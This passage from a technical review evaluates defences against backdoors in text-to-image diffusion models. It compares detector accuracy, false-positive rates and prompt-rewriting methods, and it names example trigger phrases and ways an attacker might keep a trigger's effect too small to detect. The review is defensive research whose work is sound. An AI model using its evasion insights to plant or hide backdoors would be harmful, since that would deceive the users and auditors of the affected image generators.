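The multiplier has to be fairly high because each step is another chance for a false alarm. If benign values followed a bell curve, a fixed multiplier of 2.5 would wrongly flag 0.6% of benign prompts at any one step and about 17% over 30 independent steps. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring steps are not independent, but Wang and colleagues did find that low fixed thresholds caused more false positives as the number of steps grew.

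NDDL (Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning), which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, is the white-box detector that learns how benign generation proceeds. At each step, it summarises the attention, the latent image and the predicted noise with measures such as how concentrated the attention is and how much fine detail the latent image contains. A small network, trained only on benign prompts, predicts how this summary will change by the next step. The detector averages the squared prediction errors over short windows of steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score.

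NDDL's accuracy on BadT2I was 59–64% with any one of its three signals and 99% with all three. With noise alone it was 58.7%, although TNC-Detect reached 93.8% on BadT2I using only noise predictions. How a detector summarises a signal may therefore matter as much as which signal it uses. The two groups also disagree about timing. Li and colleagues got their best results from steps 16 to 30 and their worst from the first 15, while Wang and colleagues found most anomalies early.

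### The extra computation

Running the denoiser takes most of the computing time, and one picture normally requires 50 runs. UFID generates four pictures, which requires 200 runs. BlackMirror generates five pictures in addition to the first and also runs two other models. Zhai and colleagues timed three detectors on the same graphics card and found that UFID took 33.0 seconds per prompt, T2IShield 7.4 and NaviT2I 1.2.

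The figures for T2IShield and TNC-Detect overstate the computation they add, because both work from the normal 50-step run, which the user needs anyway if the detector accepts the prompt. T2IShield reads the attention maps from that run, and TNC-Detect on average had enough evidence to decide after about 8 steps. For accepted prompts, both therefore add very little delay, while NaviT2I adds the equivalent of about 7 steps to the normal 50, or about 14%, and UFID roughly quadruples the work.

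NaviT2I tests each meaningful word in the prompt separately, so longer prompts need more runs. The average of 7 runs comes from short MS-COCO captions. At the model's limit of 77 tokens, the check could take as long as generating the picture.

### Developers' scores and retests

Wang and colleagues compared their detector with three others on five backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table gives their accuracy figures. If half the test prompts contained triggers, as seems likely, guessing would score about 50%.

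| Detector | BadT2I, invisible character | BadT2I, sentence | EvilEdit | VillanDiffusion | DreamBooth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | 51.6% | 49.6% | 51.0% | 63.7% | 53.1% | 53.8% |
| T2IShield, CDA | 50.9% | 51.1% | 49.1% | 72.4% | 58.1% | 56.5% |
| UFID | 50.9% | 58.9% | 54.2% | 91.9% | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| NaviT2I | 91.4% | 74.5% | 63.4% | 93.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
| TNC-Detect | 93.8% | 91.2% | 74.4% | 96.2% | 74.9% | 86.1% |

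Every detector did best on VillanDiffusion, the only one of the five attacks that replaces the whole picture. TNC-Detect came first on all five, but Wang and colleagues developed it. Its accuracy was only about 75% on EvilEdit and DreamBooth.

T2IShield's average is low partly because of the attacks chosen for the test. According to Guan and colleagues, its developers reported an average precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.90 on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. When Xu and colleagues retested it on these two attacks, it still caught 95% and 85% of triggered prompts, respectively, though with more false positives on VillanDiffusion. The original scores were roughly right for attacks that take over the picture but did not hold for subtler ones.

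Zhai and colleagues, who developed NaviT2I, reported an average accuracy of 89.3% over eight backdoors, compared with 75.1% in the table. Much of the gap comes from personalisation attacks. Zhai and colleagues got 95.6% on a Textual Inversion backdoor, while Wang and colleagues got 52.7% on a DreamBooth one. Wang and colleagues found that DreamBooth mostly disturbs the middle and later steps, which NaviT2I doesn't examine.

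Xu and colleagues reported that GrainPS averaged 92% precision and 91% recall across four attacks, with six backdoored models per attack. The BlackMirror comparison also includes GrainPS, but those scores evidently come from the original paper, so they aren't an independent check.

The retests sometimes contradict each other. The next table shows accuracy on EvilEdit in three papers.

| Detector | Zhai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues, NDDL |
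|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, better variant | 50.8% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| UFID | 47.2% | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| NaviT2I | 71.7% (own method) | 63.4% | 94.8% |
| TNC-Detect | – | 74.4% (own method) | – |
| NDDL | – | – | 98.5% (own method) |

In the first two papers, T2IShield is no better than guessing, while in the third it looks quite good. The difference is unlikely to come from the third paper's use of Stable Diffusion v1.5 instead of v1.4, since Wang and colleagues also tried NaviT2I on v1.5 and got only 66.1%.

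The benign prompts are a more plausible explanation. Zhai and colleagues chose 1,000 captions that all mentioned a cat and changed "cat" to "beautiful cat" in half of them, so the detector had to tell captions with the trigger from other captions about cats. Li and colleagues drew their prompts from DiffusionDB, a large collection of prompts for image generators, and do not describe a similar control. If few of their benign prompts mentioned cats, differences in subject matter could have made detection easier. NDDL's 98.5% may be real, but a retest with matched prompts would be much more convincing.

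### Published false positive rates

Only the BlackMirror paper compares false positive rates for several detectors. The GrainPS figures match those implied by the precision and recall its developers reported, assuming equal numbers of benign and triggered prompts.

| Detector | False positives, VillanDiffusion | False positives, EvilEdit | Average false positives | Average share of attacks caught |
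|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 0% | 37.9% | 48.8% | 79.6% |
| BlackMirror (own method) | 28.1% | 10.3% | 15.1% | 95.4% |
| T2IShield | 26.7% | 73.3% | 45.3% | 43.2% |
| NaviT2I | 14.0% | 18.0% | 9.3% | 84.8% |
| GrainPS (original scores, four attacks) | 5.7% | 17.3% | 8.1% | 91.0% |

T2IShield flagged benign prompts slightly more often than triggered ones, so on average its flags did not help identify attacks in this test. NaviT2I had fewer false positives than BlackMirror but missed more attacks, and neither would suit a busy service.

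Li and colleagues describe 100 benign prompts for each backdoor and target, but 100 prompts cannot produce rates of 10.34% and 28.12%. These rates match 3 out of 29 and 9 out of 32, which suggests much smaller samples. With samples that small, differences of several percentage points could be due to chance.

NaviT2I's rate of wrongly flagged prompts follows from its threshold, which is the average score of clean prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations. If the scores follow the normal distribution that the method fits to them, this threshold wrongly flags 11.5% of benign prompts, close to the 9.3% in the table. Zhai and colleagues chose 1.2 because it gave the best accuracy in a test where half the prompts contained triggers. A service that receives few attacks would need a higher multiple.

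For TNC-Detect and NDDL, only upper limits on the false positive rate are available. When a test has equal numbers of benign and triggered prompts, the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to twice the error rate. For TNC-Detect, whose accuracy averages 86.1%, that sum is 27.8 percentage points. NDDL's accuracy on Stable Diffusion v1.5 is 96.8–99%, depending on the attack, so its false positive rate on its own test prompts is at most 2–6.4%.

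### Why subtle backdoors are harder to separate

Li and colleagues give two bounds for NDDL that help to explain when detection can be reliable. Let rₜ be the summary of the generation process at step t. Normally the next summary is Fₜ(rₜ), where Fₜ is the model's usual rule for moving from one step to the next. A trigger adds a disturbance δₜ. The detector's network only approximates the normal rule, with an error of at most ηₜ. The prediction error for a benign prompt, R_benign, and for a triggered prompt, R_triggered, then satisfy:

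R_benign ≤ ηₜ

R_triggered ≥ ‖δₜ‖ − ηₜ

The second bound holds because the network's own error can cancel part of the disturbance, but never more than ηₜ of it. A threshold is certain to separate the two kinds of prompt if the smallest possible triggered error exceeds the largest possible benign one:

‖δₜ‖ − ηₜ > ηₜ, so ‖δₜ‖ > 2ηₜ

To guarantee detection, the disturbance must therefore be more than twice the normal prediction error. Suppose the normal error is at most 1. With a disturbance of 3, benign prompts score at most 1 and triggered prompts at least 2, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them perfectly. With a disturbance of 1.5, a triggered prompt might score only 0.5, and some benign prompts could score higher. Detection may still work most of the time, but it is no longer guaranteed.

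NDDL's actual score makes the condition stricter because it averages squared errors over a window. If a trigger disturbs only one step in a window of five, and the error limit is the same at every step, the guarantee requires (‖δₜ‖ − ηₜ)² > 5ηₜ², so the disturbance must exceed about 3.2 times that limit. Longer windows dilute a brief disturbance further, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that performance fell when windows were too long.

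An attacker can try to evade detection by keeping the disturbance small. Replacing a whole picture requires a large change in the generation process, but adding a small patch or swapping one animal for a similar one may require much less. The defender can respond by predicting normal generation more accurately, but harmless prompts vary a great deal, and one that the network predicts badly raises the limit for all of them. The detector also misses any disturbance that the summary's measures don't capture, because ‖δₜ‖ is then zero even if a person could easily see the change in the picture.

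The second bound also assumes that the network's error stays within ηₜ for triggered prompts, although its training data included none. This assumption is hard to check without knowing the trigger. The network may well have a larger error on such unfamiliar prompts, which would usually make an attack easier to notice.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 10 contain a trigger, and its detector has a false positive rate of 5%. The detector will wrongly refuse about 5,000 harmless requests, so even if it catches all 10 triggers, only about 1 in 500 refusals will be correct. In a test where half the prompts contained triggers, about 95% of the same detector's refusals would be correct.

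At the average rates in the BlackMirror comparison, the same service would wrongly refuse about 9,300 requests with NaviT2I and 15,100 with BlackMirror. NDDL's best result allows for a rate of up to 2%, which could still mean 2,000 wrongful refusals.

The false positive rate would have to be 0.01% for wrongful refusals to fall to about the number of attacks. If scores follow a bell curve, this requires a threshold about 3.7 standard deviations above the benign average, which would let more attacks through. This rate would also be hard to confirm. A detector with a 0.01% rate would produce no false positives in about 90% of tests on 1,000 benign prompts, but detectors with rates several times higher would often produce none either. Developers would need tens of thousands of benign prompts to tell these rates apart, and none of these tests used nearly that many.

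The figure of 10 attacks is an assumption. Triggers made of ordinary phrases could appear much more often, which would make more of the refusals correct, though most of the people refused would be innocent users. A company might also accept thousands of refusals if the target were an illegal image.

False alarms are less of a problem for an outside auditor than for a filter that acts on every request. When TNC-Detect flags a prompt for an auditor, a person can look at the picture and try the prompt again before anyone repairs the model, so a false alarm takes some staff time but doesn't deny any user a picture.

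A service could also run a detector that needs little compute on every request, and a more compute-intensive one only on the requests the first flags. If each had a 5% false positive rate and their mistakes were independent, the two together would wrongly refuse about 250 of the 100,000 requests instead of 5,000. If each caught 90% of attacks, again independently, together they would catch only 81%. Their mistakes are probably not independent, since an oddly worded prompt could confuse both, so the real number of wrong refusals would be higher. The service could also rewrite flagged prompts instead of refusing them, so that a user whose prompt was wrongly flagged would still get a picture, though a slightly different one.

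## Trials of rewriting the prompt

Prompt rewriting works without access to the model's weights and without refusing requests, so it is the most direct test of whether a black-box defender can stop a backdoor and still give users good pictures. Most of the evidence comes from two methods by the same research group. One misspells and swaps words, and the other has a language model describe the same scene in different terms.

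### Misspelling and swapping words

Chew and colleagues published the first method, textual perturbation, in 2024. It can change a prompt in three steps before the text encoder reads it:

1. It replaces characters that only look like English letters, such as the Cyrillic "о", with the letters they resemble.
2. It replaces some words with synonyms or translates them into another language, so "white cat" might become "white gato".
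3. It deletes, inserts or swaps characters at random, which can turn "beautiful" into "beautful".

Two settings control how much the text changes. One sets the share of words the software may alter, and the other limits how far a replacement may differ in meaning from the original word. The software normally skips common words such as "the" and doesn't alter the same word twice.

The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion v1.4. The Rickrolling triggers were an Odia letter and an Armenian letter that both look like an "o". "[V]" is a made-up term.

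| Attack | Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, perturbed | FID, no defence | FID, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Either letter | 100% | 0% | 41.36 | 31.25 |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% | 28.92 | 22.73 |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 100% | 30% | 38.67 | 26.12 |
| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 37.97 | 31.13 |
| Textual Inversion | "[V]" | 100% | 0% | 41.85 | 31.07 |

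The defence stopped Rickrolling and Textual Inversion completely and most of the VillanDiffusion attacks. The printed examples also show the requested pictures returning.

The first step alone should be enough against Rickrolling, since it removes the foreign letter that acts as the trigger. It would also leave a prompt written only in English letters unchanged. This is an inference, because the results don't separate the effects of the steps. The first step would not help against triggers made of ordinary words.

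FID improved in every test, by 6 to 13 points. Chew and colleagues concluded that the changes to meaning were acceptable, but they chose different settings for each attack to preserve more of the original meaning. For Rickrolling, the software could alter half the words, with a tight limit on how much the meaning could change, while for "latte coffee" it could alter all of them with no such limit. A defender who doesn't know which attack is present can't tune the settings this way. They suggest that a single group of settings is feasible but leave finding one to future work.

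### Why the measurements of quality clash

Two later measurements found severe damage. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same settings for every attack. The software could alter every word. It replaced lookalike characters, substituted synonyms and then randomly changed spellings.

The security results closely matched those from 2024, with an ASR of 0% for Rickrolling and 28% for VillanDiffusion. But the average CLIP score on benign prompts fell by 43%, from 23.41 to 13.27 (these scores are 100 times the usual similarity). In the BlackMirror tests, the drop was only about a third when a backdoor replaced the whole picture. The score from BLIP, another model that matches images with text, fell from 60.84 to 3.26, so the pictures had apparently lost almost all connection with the prompts.

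Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they compared the pictures with the original prompts or the altered ones. Using the altered prompts would exaggerate the damage, because a misspelled word matches no picture well. But they also print corrupted pictures that a clean model generated from altered prompts, so the scores reflect real damage.

Chew and colleagues, who developed textual perturbation, later found a large loss of quality too. Their PEPPER paper reports an FID of 85.11 for an EvilEdit model with textual perturbation, compared with 12.05 without a defence.

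Different settings explain part of the disagreement. In the 2025 test, the software could alter twice as many words as in the original Rickrolling test, and the limit on changes of meaning was five times looser. But settings can't explain all of it, because in the original "latte coffee" test the software could also alter every word, and FID still improved from 28.92 to 22.73.

The prompts probably matter more. Chew and colleagues used 3,000 captions describing celebrity faces for the 2024 FID scores. If the software garbles "glasses" in such a caption, the model can still draw a face from the other words. The later comparison appears to use short prompts, since its undefended FID matches the short-prompt result for the same trigger. A short prompt such as "a photo of a boat" has only one word that identifies the subject, so misspelling it can change the whole picture.

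The choice of measure adds to the difference. FID ignores the prompts, so some missing glasses would barely affect it, but they could show up in a score that compares each picture with its prompt.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that textual perturbation stops many attacks, but not that it preserves quality. The gentler settings may do less harm, but checking this would require measuring how well the resulting pictures match ordinary, varied prompts, which the 2024 test did not do.

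### Describing the same look in different words

PEPPER uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to rewrite the whole prompt in words that describe the same look, with a few added details. Chew and colleagues expect these "sensory synonyms" to avoid the attack and the added details to dilute any remaining part of the trigger.

The idea comes from PGJ, an attack that gets bloody pictures past content filters by asking for watermelon juice. PEPPER's instructions use the same example. A service that adopts PEPPER should run its content filter on the user's original prompt, because the rewritten one may hide what the user asked for.

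To test whether simpler rewriting would be enough, Chew and colleagues compared several methods on the EvilEdit model with the trigger "mb pen". Synonym replacement raised the FID from 12.05 to as much as 48.61, yet the attack still succeeded every time. Paraphrasing gave an FID of 11.19, but the attack succeeded almost every time. PEPPER reduced the attack success rate to about zero, with an FID of 37.95.

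Synonym replacement was the worst option because it changed ordinary users' pictures without removing the backdoor, perhaps because it left "mb" in the prompt. The paraphrasing result shows that rewording a prompt need not raise the FID. PEPPER's extra 26 points must therefore come from something beyond ordinary rewording, such as stranger substitutes or added details, but the comparison does not show which matters more.

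### Results on long and short prompts

Chew and colleagues also tested PEPPER on nine triggers, using the long MS-COCO captions and the short templates. Each cell in the table gives the ASR, measured with CLIP, followed by the FID on benign prompts.

| Attack and trigger | Long, no defence | Long, PEPPER | Short, no defence | Short, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, Odia letter | 50% / 23.38 | 0% / 31.76 | 100% / 12.71 | 0% / 27.03 |
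| Rickrolling, Armenian letter | 67% / 23.38 | 0% / 31.76 | 100% / 12.71 | 0% / 27.03 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 100% / 27.18 | 81% / 35.77 | 97% / 26.58 | 100% / 32.41 |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 43% / 28.74 | 3% / 36.37 | 56% / 26.71 | 0% / 34.72 |
| VillanDiffusion, "[V]" | 50% / 32.43 | 17% / 42.85 | 100% / 79.92 | 10% / 74.80 |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 30% / 22.66 | 0% / 32.10 | 100% / 13.39 | 0% / 33.54 |
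| Textual Inversion, "[V]" | 21% / 22.86 | 0% / 32.38 | 100% / 12.00 | 1% / 36.33 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 2% / 23.66 | 3% / 32.11 | 100% / 21.60 | 32% / 50.38 |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 0% / 24.04 | 1% / 32.50 | 100% / 12.05 | 1% / 37.95 |

On long prompts, PEPPER raised the FID by 8 to 10 points for every trigger, or about a third on average. The increase is similar for all attacks, so it probably comes from the rewriting itself and would also appear with a clean model.

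The benefit varied a lot between attacks. PEPPER stopped Rickrolling and Textual Inversion completely. It made no difference against EvilEdit on long prompts, because that attack already failed on them without a defence.

The clearest failure was the trigger "latte coffee", which still activated the backdoor on 81% of long prompts and all short ones. This fits poorly with the paper's explanation of PEPPER, because Chew and colleagues use the same phrase as their example, where it becomes "beige beverage" and escapes the attack. In a rewritten prompt that they print, GPT-4.1 produced "a cup of creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage", which still closely describes a latte. The 2024 method did better on the same trigger, with an ASR of 28%, though on different prompts. This may be because misspelling breaks up the phrase, while a careful description leaves it recognisable to the model.

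Short prompts give better evidence of security, because nearly all the attacks worked on them before the defence. PEPPER cut the ASR to 1% or less for six of the nine triggers. But it also reduced output quality more, raising the FID by 14 to 29 points, excluding VillanDiffusion.

The amount of added text may explain the larger loss. In one example, PEPPER expanded "A photo of beautiful car" from 5 words to 25, adding a sunlit city street. A 12-word caption about a man in a park grew to only 22 words. A short prompt leaves more for the language model to add, so the picture can move further from what the image generator would have produced by default.

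Chew and colleagues repeated the long-prompt test with Gemma-3-4B, a small open model that a defender can run without sending users' prompts to another company. The average ASR was 10%, compared with 12% for GPT-4.1. They describe the FID as comparable too, but it averaged about 39, compared with 34 for GPT-4.1 and 25 with no defence. By this measure, Gemma reduced output quality about one and a half times as much as GPT-4.1 did.

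### Whether only the style changes

Chew and colleagues attribute the rise in FID to a change of style rather than a loss of content. The distinction matters to users because someone who asks for a car may not mind different lighting but will mind if the picture doesn't show a car.

Some of the rewritten prompts fit their explanation. "Man in a park taking a picture with his phone. beautiful car" became a description of a gentleman in a green space with a handheld device and "a stylish shiny automobile parked nearby". The scene is nearly the same, although the generated image might show a camera instead of a phone.

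Other rewrites change what the user asked for. "Beautiful car" became a "stunning metallic chariot". The same prompt mentions glossy paint and a city street, so the model may well draw a car, but a literal chariot would also fit the words. A bathroom sink "with large mirror" became a washbasin topped with "a generous glass panel", which could describe a window or a shower screen.

In one printed pair, the original caption describes a person lying on a bed, and the rewritten caption describes a wooden workstation beside several glass panes. The two are so different that the captions may be mismatched in the table. If the pairing is correct, the rewriting lost the whole subject.

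Made-up terms are a particular problem for PEPPER. It turned "a photo of sks" into a photograph of sporting rifles beside ammunition boxes, evidently because the SKS is also a rifle. In the sink example, it dropped the trigger "[V]". Both results count as successes against a backdoor, but people commonly use terms like these for harmless purposes, such as teaching a model to draw their dog. PEPPER might make such a model produce rifles, and would probably stop it from drawing the dog.

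These examples all come from prompts with triggers, but the same instructions apply to benign prompts. The examples show that some of the changes affect content, but they don't show how often this happens. The paraphrasing result also counts against a purely stylistic explanation, or at least shows that rewriting doesn't have to cause the change of style.

FID can't show whether the stylistic explanation is right. In a skiing scene that Chew and colleagues point to, the people disappeared after T2IShield edited the model, whereas PEPPER kept them. Yet T2IShield usually had the better FID on long prompts. A more useful test would base the questions in Lin and colleagues' ACC measure on the user's original prompt and answer them for pictures made before and after rewriting. If the answers stayed the same while FID rose, the stylistic explanation would be much more convincing.

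### Combining PEPPER with other defences

A rewritten prompt is still an ordinary prompt, so it can go through a second defence. Chew and colleagues combined PEPPER with T2IShield, which edits the model, and with UFID, which only blocks prompts and so has no FID scores. The table gives averages over the nine triggers, with the ASR again measured using CLIP.

| Defence | ASR, long | FID, long | ASR, short | FID, short |
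|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25.4 | 95% | 24.2 |
| PEPPER | 12% | 34.2 | 16% | 39.4 |
| T2IShield | 29% | 26.5 | 69% | 31.9 |
| T2IShield and PEPPER | 8% | 25.9 | 15% | 37.3 |
| UFID | 23% | – | 67% | – |
| UFID and PEPPER | 3% | – | 5% | – |

UFID and PEPPER complement each other. UFID is good at catching VillanDiffusion, including the "latte coffee" trigger that PEPPER misses, while PEPPER stops Rickrolling and Textual Inversion. On short prompts, Chew and colleagues report that the combination has an ASR of zero for every trigger when GPT-4o judges the pictures. However, CLIP still found the target in 30% of the pictures for "beautiful cat".

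Refusing benign prompts could be a serious drawback of this combination, but the paper does not report how many it refuses. UFID wrongly flagged almost half of all benign prompts in the BlackMirror comparison. Adding PEPPER could make this worse, because a long, detailed prompt produces pictures that are more alike, which UFID treats as suspicious. Users whose prompts passed would still get a picture of the rewritten prompt.

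Quality looks much better when PEPPER is combined with T2IShield, at least on long prompts. PEPPER alone raised the average FID from 25.4 to 34.2, but adding T2IShield brought it back to 25.9. For seven of the nine triggers, the FID with both defences was within 0.4 points of the baseline.

This is hard to explain if PEPPER rewrote every prompt. T2IShield edits the model, but there is no obvious reason why that would undo the effect of different wording on harmless pictures. The scores look more like those of benign captions that reached the model unchanged. Perhaps PEPPER rewrote only the prompts that T2IShield had flagged.

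The paper never describes such a rule. According to Chew and colleagues, the other defence takes PEPPER's output and then follows its own procedure, which implies that the rewriting comes first and applies to every prompt. The short-prompt results also fit this description, since the combined FID of 37.3 is close to the 39.4 for PEPPER alone. T2IShield might have flagged far more of the short benign prompts than the long ones, or the researchers might have calculated the two sets of FID scores differently. Without an explanation, the long-prompt result is weak evidence that adding T2IShield restores quality.

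T2IShield can also degrade image quality itself. On short prompts, it raised the FID from 13.39 to 55.12 for the Textual Inversion model with the "beautiful car" trigger, and from 12.05 to 60.87 for the EvilEdit model with "mb pen". Adding PEPPER reduced both scores to about 35, possibly because T2IShield then made fewer or different edits.

### Rewriting only suspicious prompts

Even if PEPPER did not work this way in the tests, rewriting only flagged prompts is a promising idea. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share f of benign prompts. If Q₀ is the average quality score of pictures from original prompts and Q₁ is the average for rewritten ones, the overall average is:

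Q = (1 − f) · Q₀ + f · Q₁

If a detector wrongly flags 10% of benign prompts and only flagged prompts are perturbed, the CLIP scores that Zhang and colleagues measured for textual perturbation give a benign average of 0.9 × 23.41 + 0.1 × 13.27, or about 22.40. The average loss falls from 10.14 points, when every prompt is perturbed, to 1.01. This assumes that perturbation lowers the scores of flagged benign prompts by the same average amount as the rest.

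The average CLIP score understates the remaining harm, because one user in ten still gets a badly damaged picture and even unrelated pictures score well above zero. In the same calculation, BLIP scores fall from 60.84 to 55.08. This 9.5% loss, compared with 4.3% by CLIP, better reflects how little of their request a tenth of users get. A refusal might be preferable for those users.

Selective rewriting makes more sense with a milder method such as PEPPER, where most users whose prompts are wrongly flagged should still get something close to what they wanted. How much quality it preserves is harder to calculate, because PEPPER's published quality scores are FIDs. The formula doesn't apply to them, since the FID of a mixed set of pictures is not the average of the FIDs of its parts. CLIP scores or ACC for PEPPER's benign pictures would make the calculation possible.

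The cost in security depends on the detector, since any triggered prompt it misses reaches the model unchanged. If the detector catches a share d of attacks, the undefended ASR is a and the ASR after rewriting is r, the overall ASR is:

ASR = (1 − d) · a + d · r

Suppose an attack always works without a defence and never works after rewriting. Rewriting every prompt would then reduce the ASR to zero. With selective rewriting, the ASR would equal the share of attacks the detector missed.

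That share can be large. Li and colleagues, who developed the NDDL detector, tested UFID on Rickrolling with a set of prompts, half of which contained triggers. UFID classified only 62% of the prompts correctly, which means that its false positive rate and its share of missed attacks add up to 76 percentage points. If it wrongly flagged 10% of benign prompts, it would miss 66% of attacks. T2IShield, which needs white-box access, was 85.5% accurate in the same test, so it would miss 19% of attacks at the same false positive rate.

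BlackMirror looks like a better choice for a black-box defender. Going by its developers' tests, a service that sent the prompts BlackMirror flags to PEPPER instead of refusing them would rewrite about 15% of harmless prompts and pass the rest to the model unchanged. Each false alarm would then do less harm, so the service could also lower the threshold to catch more attacks. The loss on harmless prompts would be smaller than with either method alone, but about 5% of attacks would get through and BlackMirror would have to generate extra pictures.

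A defender could reduce the loss further by rewriting only the suspicious words. NDDL, which needs white-box access, can locate them. For each word in a flagged prompt, it tries several replacements that carry little meaning and recalculates the prompt's anomaly score for each. If the median score falls far enough below the original, it marks the word as part of the trigger. Using several replacements reduces the risk that one of them interacts with the backdoor. Li and colleagues first test the replacements on benign prompts and discard those that change the score too much.

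The method identified the complete trigger in 98.8% of prompts when the trigger was a single token and in 98.5% when it was the phrase "cool car". For a whole-sentence trigger, the figure fell to 89.2%, still higher than 81.5% for NaviT2I and 73.8% for T2IShield.

If "cool car" were the trigger in a long description of a street, a language model could change only those two words and leave the buildings, people and weather as the user described them. The extra computation could be considerable. Testing 10 words with 5 replacements each would require 50 more runs of the image generator, although only for flagged prompts, and each run might be able to stop before the final step. Li and colleagues measured how accurately NDDL finds the trigger, but not how rewriting the trigger affects the image.

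A black-box defender can't calculate NDDL's score, but may be able to get similar information from the pictures. BlackMirror already identifies requested objects that are missing from a picture. If a prompt mentions a dog and a sofa and only the dog is repeatedly missing, a rewriter could start by rewriting the words that describe the dog. This would not work for a backdoor that adds a patch or changes the style, because all the requested objects may still appear.

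## Tests on a common benchmark, on newer models and against informed attackers

Most published scores for a defence come from its own developers, who chose the backdoors, the prompts and the image generator. A defender may face a different attack in a newer generator, and the scores may not hold there.

### A shared set of attacks

Lin and colleagues released the BackdoorDM benchmark in February 2025, partly because differences between earlier tests made fair comparison difficult. It includes four defences: Elijah, TERD, T2IShield and textual perturbation. Mo, Huang and colleagues published TERD, a defence for unconditional models, in 2024. Like Elijah, it begins by reconstructing the trigger. It then checks how far noise containing the trigger departs from ordinary random noise.

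A common protocol cannot rank all four defences on one scale, because Elijah and TERD look for a noise pattern in unconditional models, while T2IShield and textual perturbation work on prompts. The quality measures differ too, since a CLIP score needs a prompt. A benchmark can fairly compare Elijah with TERD, or T2IShield with textual perturbation, and a defender rarely has to choose between the two pairs. All four date from 2023 or 2024, before BlackMirror, TNC-Defense and NDDL.

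Li and colleagues used the benchmark's attacks to test BlackMirror, their newer black-box detector, on Stable Diffusion v1.5. They tested eight backdoors, then repeated the test with the same kinds of attack but different targets. The table compares BlackMirror with UFID, the black-box filter that looks for overly similar pictures. Each cell gives the share of attacks caught, followed by the share of benign prompts wrongly flagged.

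| Attack | First target; second target | UFID, first | UFID, second | BlackMirror, first | BlackMirror, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object | Dog to cat; motorbike to bike | 76% / 52% | 72% / 68% | 90% / 14% | 52% / 20% |
| EvilEdit | Cat to zebra; dog to cat | 67% / 38% | 83% / 60% | 86% / 10% | 90% / 10% |
| Textual Inversion | Dog to cat; backpack to clock | 74% / 52% | 80% / 68% | 96% / 0% | 90% / 13% |
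| Rickrolling, object | Dog to cat; dog to bird | 100% / 60% | 100% / 54% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 4% |
| VillanDiffusion | Two different fixed images | 83% / 0% | 96% / 66% | 100% / 28% | 96% / 8% |
| BadT2I, patch | Two different patches | 84% / 60% | 52% / 52% | 96% / 16% | 100% / 24% |
| Rickrolling, style | Black and white; pixel art | 65% / 68% | 24% / 60% | 100% / 20% | 100% / 4% |
| BadT2I, style | Black and white; oil painting | 88% / 60% | 25% / 41% | 96% / 28% | 92% / 4% |
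| Average | | 80% / 49% | 66% / 59% | 95% / 15% | 90% / 11% |

BlackMirror still performed well on average, but poorly on one backdoor. It detected only 52% of attacks that turned a motorbike into a bike, compared with 90% of those that turned a dog into a cat. This is probably because "bike" can mean a bicycle or a motorbike. If the language model lists a motorbike in the prompt and the vision-language model lists a bike in the picture, the detector may not treat them as different objects.

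The same ambiguity may have affected the scoring. Li and colleagues used a vision-language model to check whether each picture contained the target, and so whether the attack had worked. The model might have counted a motorbike as a "bike", in which case BlackMirror's acceptance of a harmless picture would have been scored as an error.

The style results are less impressive than they look because both new targets, pixel art and oil painting, are among the six styles BlackMirror checks for. The second test therefore provides little evidence about other styles.

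UFID's results changed much more. On VillanDiffusion, the attack it is best suited to, it flagged none of the benign prompts in the first test and about two thirds in the second. On the two new styles, it flagged benign prompts more often than triggered ones.

The second test also reversed the ranking of UFID and a very simple detector that Li and colleagues included, which flags a prompt when the CLIP score between prompt and picture is low. UFID had the higher F1 score on the first targets (72% to 66%) but the lower one on the second (59% to 68%). Testing only one target per attack can therefore give the wrong ranking.

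### Triggers that have no effect

Detectors are also hard to compare because researchers label failed attacks differently. Suppose a prompt contains the trigger "beautiful cat" but the backdoored model still draws a cat. Li and colleagues count this prompt as benign in their BlackMirror test because the user got the right picture.

This rule helps to explain the odd false positive rates in the results. For the first EvilEdit backdoor, the false positive rate matches 3 out of 29 and the detection rate matches 18 out of 21. Together these make 50 prompts, which fits a test with 25 benign prompts and 25 triggered ones, where the attack failed on 4 of the triggered prompts and they were counted as benign. Most of BlackMirror's other scores fit the same total of 50.

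Wang and colleagues describe their test sets by whether a prompt contains the trigger, which could make their detector look worse than it is. In their repair trial, the undefended EvilEdit backdoor worked on 46.8% of triggered prompts. If it worked equally often in their detection test, about 266 of the 500 triggered prompts produced no zebra. A detector that flagged every prompt on which the backdoor worked and no others would then have scored 73.4%, compared with 74.4% for TNC-Detect.

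Its apparently mediocre result on EvilEdit may therefore be close to the best a detector of active backdoors could do. The calculation is rough because the classifier that measured the ASR gives each picture only one label, so it may have missed some zebras. Failed triggers can't explain the similar score on DreamBooth, where the backdoor worked 93% of the time.

The better rule depends on what the defender wants. A service that wants to avoid wrongful refusals should count a failed trigger as benign, since refusing the request denies the user a correct picture. An auditor looking for a backdoored model might also want to catch failed triggers. Ideally, a common benchmark would report results under both rules.

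### Detection on newer image generators

Most backdoor tests have used Stable Diffusion v1.4 or v1.5. Two groups also tried detectors on SDXL, a larger model that still uses a U-Net, and on transformer-based generators. Even these newer models date from 2023 and 2024.

Wang and colleagues tested NaviT2I, which measures how each word changes the network's activations, alongside their own TNC-Detect. NaviT2I's average accuracy fell from 70.7% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 to 51.2% on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, about the same as guessing. The first average covers four backdoors and the second only two, both from BadT2I. On those two, NaviT2I scored 81.3% on the older model, so the averages understate the fall.

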